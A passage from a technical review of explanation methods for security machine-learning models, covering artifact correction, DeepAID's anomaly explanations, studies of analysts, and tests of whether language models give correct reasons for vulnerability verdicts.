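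One result from Bhalla and colleagues resembles the objection to explanation penalties. To strengthen refusals, they pushed the model's activations along a "refusal" direction while training it on the chosen answers. Afterwards this direction had less influence on the model's behaviour, as if training had compensated for the push. Applying the push on the rejected answers instead worked better. They suggest that reward shaping avoids the problem because it does not force the correction through a single layer. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also acts inside the model, removing an unwanted concept's representation during fine-tuning.

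### Corrections that need no explanations

Once somebody has identified an artifact, a builder can often correct for it without explanations. In reweighting, the builder sorts the training examples by label and artifact and gives each group the same total weight. Of the intrusion detector's 10,000 connections, 9,800 have an address that agrees with the label and 200 do not. If each of the 200 counts 49 times, the address no longer predicts the label. The model then gives the address no weight and scores 90% everywhere, as it does with a very strong explanation penalty.

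The drawback is that the model learns mostly from the exceptions. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 784 for these weights, so estimates are about as precise as they would be with 784 equally weighted connections. Labelling errors are a greater danger. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, 98 ordinary connections will look like exceptions and make up a third of the heavily weighted group.

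Reweighting is simpler than penalising explanations, and it acts on what the artifact predicts instead of on a particular measure of relevance. It fails when the training data contain no exceptions, meaning examples where the artifact predicts the wrong label, as in Marks and colleagues' training data. They note that nearly all earlier methods need data in which the unintended signal predicts the label less well than the intended one. Such data may not exist when the classes come from entirely different sources. A person who can recognise the artifact in an explanation, and knows that it is irrelevant, can then provide the information missing from the data. Where exceptions do exist, explanations are still useful for discovering which artifact to correct, but the correction does not require them.

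#### Edited code

Sometimes the task itself shows that a feature is irrelevant. Renaming a variable never makes a program safer, so a developer can train a vulnerability detector to ignore names without knowing whether it relies on them. *Coca* (Cao, Lo and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to three detectors based on graph neural networks, which represent a program as statements and the connections between them. The system makes six kinds of edit that preserve a program's meaning, such as renaming variables, replacing one kind of loop with another, and swapping statements that don't depend on each other. Training then makes the detector's internal representations of a program and its edited copy more similar. A second loss term does the same for programs with the same label.

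The table gives F1 scores in percent, and the overlap between the lines that a separate explanation of each detection picked out and the lines that annotators had connected with the flaw. Overlap is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, Coca | Match, ordinary | Match, Coca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 32.0 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 39.6 |
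| ReVeal | 34.6 | 38.1 | 34.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepWuKong | 27.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

Coca does not use explanations to guide training, so it supports using them to check a repair rather than to make one. Cao and colleagues conclude that the improved detectors pick up real features of vulnerabilities. The F1 scores are weak evidence for this, because the data include Devign and BigVul, where Risse and colleagues found that most of the "vulnerable" labels they checked were wrong. The edited code alone also does not explain the gain, because detectors trained on it with two other versions of the loss scored lower than the ordinary ones.

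The closer match with the annotated lines is better evidence, and another explanation method showed a similar improvement. The closer match could still mean either that the detectors rely more on the flaws or that steadier detectors are easier to explain. Risse and Böhme's earlier experiment is also a reason for caution, because detectors trained on one kind of harmless edit were still affected by other kinds. Testing Coca's detectors on both the flawed and repaired versions of the same code would test Cao and colleagues' conclusion more directly.

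## Using explanations in deployed systems

The demand that explanations become "an integral part" of every deep learning system could refer to at least four uses of explanations after a model is trained, which involve different people.

| Use | Who reads the explanations | What can change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Check before release | developers | the training data or the model |
| Explanation attached to each alert | the analyst handling the alert | one decision |
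| New audit when the data drift | whoever maintains the detector | the decision to retrain |
| Corrections fed back to the detector | analysts | later alerts of the same kind |

Only the check before release resembles what Warnecke and colleagues did in 2019. Explanations attached to alerts are poorly suited to discovering artifacts, because an analyst sees one alert at a time. For the two-cue intrusion detector, the explanation of every alert would point mainly to the address, which looks reasonable in any single case. The analyst also sees no explanation for attacks that the detector misses, because they raise no alert.

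An audit can miss drift if it only lists the top features. Suppose the detector is moved to the network with random addresses, where it does no better than guessing. The address is still the most relevant feature for every connection, with the same weight as before, so the list would look unchanged. But the behaviour now counts against the detector's answer in 50% of connections, up from 11.6%. Counting these conflicts would reveal the drift without new labels.

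### Checking labels before training

Explanations can also test the labels themselves. Malware collections use short tags for a sample's family or behaviour, and software assigns most of them automatically. In *TagVet*, Pirch, Warnecke and colleagues (2021) ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They trained a convolutional network to predict the tags from the recorded system calls, then used LRP to find the calls behind each prediction. A highly ranked token within a call may be as uninformative as the word "true", so TagVet shows it with the call it belongs to.

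The collection contained 5,217 Windows samples from 71 families. The network's accuracy was 92% to 97%, depending on the type of tag. Most explanations the researchers inspected made sense. For the tag "attempts to connect to unavailable TCP servers", for instance, the top-ranked calls were failed connection attempts.

The AutoIt family was an exception. AutoIt is a scripting language for Windows, and one of the network's main cues for the family was a window named "autoit v3". When the researchers sorted all the malware into 30 clusters by behaviour, the 136 AutoIt samples were spread across 15 of them. The label therefore seems to reflect the language the malware was written in, not what it does. A detector of malicious behaviour trained on this label would learn an artifact.

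The scattering across clusters would have raised this suspicion without any explanations. The explanation showed how the network could predict the label anyway. It doesn't show how the virus scanners arrived at the label, because TagVet's network only imitates them and sees only recorded behaviour, while a scanner can also read the file.

### Comparing an anomaly with something normal

The intrusion detector Kitsune has no concept of an attack, because it learns from normal traffic alone. Asking which features made it answer "attack" is therefore not quite the right question. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, ask instead what would have to change for the detector to accept the traffic as normal. For an anomaly x°, they look for a reference x* that solves

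minimise ‖x* − x°‖₂ + λ · ‖x* − x°‖₀, subject to E(x*) < t

E is Kitsune's error in reproducing its input, and t is the alarm threshold. The first term keeps the reference close to the anomaly, and the second counts the features in which they differ. The explanation is the difference x° − x*.

A count has no useful gradient, so DeepAID approximates the solution in steps:

1. It starts the search at the anomaly, or at a random point close by, which makes the result harder for an attacker to manipulate.
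2. It moves x* by gradient descent to bring the error just below the threshold without going far from the anomaly.
3. It picks the feature with the largest product of gradient and value, and resets all the others to their values in the anomaly.
4. It repeats this, 20 times by default, and keeps the K features that mattered most over all the rounds.

In one example, an infected device scanned its local network for other machines. DeepAID reported that one source had sent about 100,000 packets in a five-second window, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and that the packet lengths hardly varied. An expert would recognise this as a scan. From this case and one other, Han and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned the rules experts expect.

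That conclusion is too generous, because the experts in these cases already knew what the attack was, which makes almost any related feature look sensible. Packet volume is also the cue that Jacobs and colleagues disrupted to make an attack look normal to Kitsune. The explanation may well be accurate, but the reliance on packet volume that it describes is also a weakness.

DeepAID was more useful for finding a programming error. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had enormous reproduction errors, and the explanations pointed to packet-length correlations of around 10²⁸, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Kitsune's code only approximated these features. When Han and colleagues calculated them exactly, false alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct alarms fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. A simple check on the range of each input would also have caught the error.

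#### Storing analysts' corrections

A second component, Distiller, lets an analyst attach a verdict to an explanation and applies it to similar anomalies later. It turns each of the K features in an explanation into a state, defined by the feature and by which of 20 intervals its value falls into. The states are arranged from most to least important. One table, P₁, stores how often one state follows another, and a second, P₂, stores how often a state goes with each verdict. The match between a new explanation s₁, …, s_K and a verdict r is

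match = (1/K) · Σᵢ P₂(r | sᵢ) · P₁(s₂ | s₁) · … · P₁(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁)

For i = 1, only the P₂ term applies. Suppose an analyst has labelled an explanation with the states a, b, c as "address scan" and another with d, e, c as "port scan". State c now counts half towards each label. If a, b, c appears again, its match is (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83 for "address scan" and 0.17 for "port scan".

To reduce false alarms, Han and colleagues stored the explanations of ten of them with the verdict "normal". The table shows the share of harmless traffic that still raised an alarm afterwards, in tests with five and ten types of attack.

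| Test | Kitsune alone | Distiller, K = 5 | Distiller, K = 10 | Distiller, K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 types of attack | 8.16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 types of attack | 8.45% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 2.20% |

In the second test, false alarms fell from 84,500 per million harmless packets to between 200 and 22,000. Longer explanations did worse because they more often contain states that belong to conflicting verdicts.

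Ten corrections probably don't account for all of this, because the share of attacks detected also rose, from about 97% to almost 100%, and a rule that marks traffic as normal cannot detect an additional attack. The test used the same data as an earlier experiment in which Distiller had stored 200 labelled examples of each type of attack, so Distiller apparently had 1,000 to 2,000 other rules.

Han and colleagues also ran the test without analysts. They considered human feedback too subjective for a fair test, so they took the verdicts from the datasets' labels, which meant every correction was right. In practice, an analyst who mistakes an attack for normal traffic would teach Distiller to dismiss similar attacks. The researchers acknowledge that DeepAID's usefulness may depend on the operators' expertise.

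Distiller runs after the detector and doesn't change the network. If an artifact causes the false alarms, Distiller can hide them while the artifact still causes missed attacks. Changing the network requires retraining, and Distiller can help choose the data by selecting false alarms that don't resemble anything it has stored. Retraining on 30% of the false alarms, selected this way, removed more false alarms than retraining on a random 60%.

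### What analysts do with explanations

DeepAID's design assumes that analysts read explanations and judge them well. In *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 security practitioners about four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the history of the suspicious object. For each kind, between 14 and 16 of them thought it would help.

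Highlighted features could help the participants check a model, but to respond to an alert they also wanted to know who was attacking, whether the attack was part of a pattern and which addresses to block. One manager said he knew nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating it first, so an explanation would not replace that step. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade someone to dismiss a real attack. For most participants, the main obstacle to using machine learning was still its errors, above all false alarms. They did not always find hand-written rules easy to understand either, since the person who has to interpret a rule is often not its author.

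The participants were giving opinions on explanations that the interviewers described to them, not on tools they had to rely on. Only two of the 18 had the job title of security analyst, and seven were managers. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) used mock dashboards to survey analysts, who also complained of false alarms and missing context.

Explanations can also help attackers. In his thesis, Warnecke describes attacks that exploit weaknesses revealed by explanation methods. Such attacks are a reason not to show every customer the full relevance scores.

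*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested how four styles of explanation affected the decisions of twelve analysts and twelve graduate students, who classified simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. The style affected their accuracy, trust and workload. But each person judged only four alerts per style, so there were only 96 decisions per style. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Every condition also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the styles is better than no explanation.

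A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's security alerts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 working SOC analysts sent to a language model over ten months, about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of evidence and gather context, not for high-stakes decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, reports that they preferred evidence they could use to decide for themselves. They asked the model to explain events on the network rather than why a detector had raised an alarm.

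The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) follows the same preference. Two researchers working inside an operations centre saw that analysts collected evidence from several systems for each alert. They built an assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. They first used it on their own alerts, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. Use was voluntary and limited to experienced staff, so the trial is a weak test of whether beginners would accept the assistant's mistakes.

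Checking such output also takes time. *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) reports on a survey of 856 security professionals who work with AI, which found that AI shifts their effort towards verifying its output. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications, identifies both too much and too little trust as problems.

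There is decent evidence that analysts want context, but very little on whether a list of relevant features improves their decisions about real alerts. None of these studies tested whether analysts would notice that a detector relied on an artifact.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which fits what analysts ask for better than a list of scores. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested whether such reasons are correct. They gave ten models 114 real pieces of vulnerable code and the repaired versions, along with related code from the same project. Each model had to say whether the code was vulnerable and, if so, name the cause. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with a human-checked reference. Experts also judged 400 answers, and by their judgments GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases it had marked as mismatches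 and 1.5% of those it had marked as matches.

Wrong reasons accompanied 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer. A programmer who trusted the report would have repaired the wrong line, because the flaw was in a call to `strncpy` that read beyond the end of its source. The model had described that call as good practice.

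The 30.3% is less surprising given how often the verdicts were right. With the basic prompt, the models gave 1,172 correct verdicts in 2,280 attempts, or 51%, and with a hint about the type of flaw they reached 54%. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have done about as well. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which are unlikely to have sound reasons behind them.

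Lu and colleagues next tested whether models still reason correctly about a flaw after harmless edits to the program. They took 100 short test programs and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then renamed variables, added code that does nothing and made other harmless changes, but kept the lines that caused the flaw the same. The table gives the reasoning F1 score in percent for six of the ten models. A model gets credit for finding a flaw only if both the verdict and the cause are right.

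| Model | Basic prompt, original | Basic prompt, edited | With hint, original | With hint, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

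The average score halved with the basic prompt, falling by 26.7 percentage points (the paper writes "26.7%"), and fell by 14.5 points with the hint. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on features of the code unrelated to the flaw. The test suite is public, so the models may also have seen the original programs in training and recalled the answers. Either way, the reasons the models gave for the original programs looked better founded than they were. The ten models are no longer current, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

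Lu and colleagues then trained a model with eight billion parameters to write its reasoning as a graph, in which every step must name the earlier steps it depends on. Training rewarded complete graphs that reached the right conclusion. The model's reasoning score was 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the hint. The graph format makes reports easier to check, but, as with explanation penalties, training can improve the explanation without changing what the verdict depends on.

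#### Fluent reasons and relevance scores

A language model can give a correct reason that isn't the reason for its verdict, because it writes explanations the way it writes any other text. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. One written before the verdict can, but the model may still respond to something else, such as the length of the function, and write the sort of sentence that usually appears in vulnerability reports, which would read just as well.

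A relevance score is stronger evidence about the model because it comes from the computation that produced the answer, or from the model's answers to altered inputs. The scores can still mislead, but anyone with access to the model can recompute them, remove the top features and measure how the model's answers change, which can expose the error.

A relevance score can mark `strncpy` and a buffer size as relevant, but it cannot show that the copy reads past the end of the source. It also cannot identify a check that the programmer left out, because a missing check is not an input feature. A written reason can describe both problems, and someone can test it by running the program, so it is useful as a hypothesis about the code even when it is poor evidence about the model.

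A developer can also test whether a model's written explanation reflects how it reached its verdict, by changing only what the explanation identifies as the problem. In the `sprintf` example, the developer would add a length check to the `sprintf` call and run the model again. If the model still classifies the function as vulnerable, even though it found no problem with `strncpy`, its verdict probably depended on something missing from the explanation.
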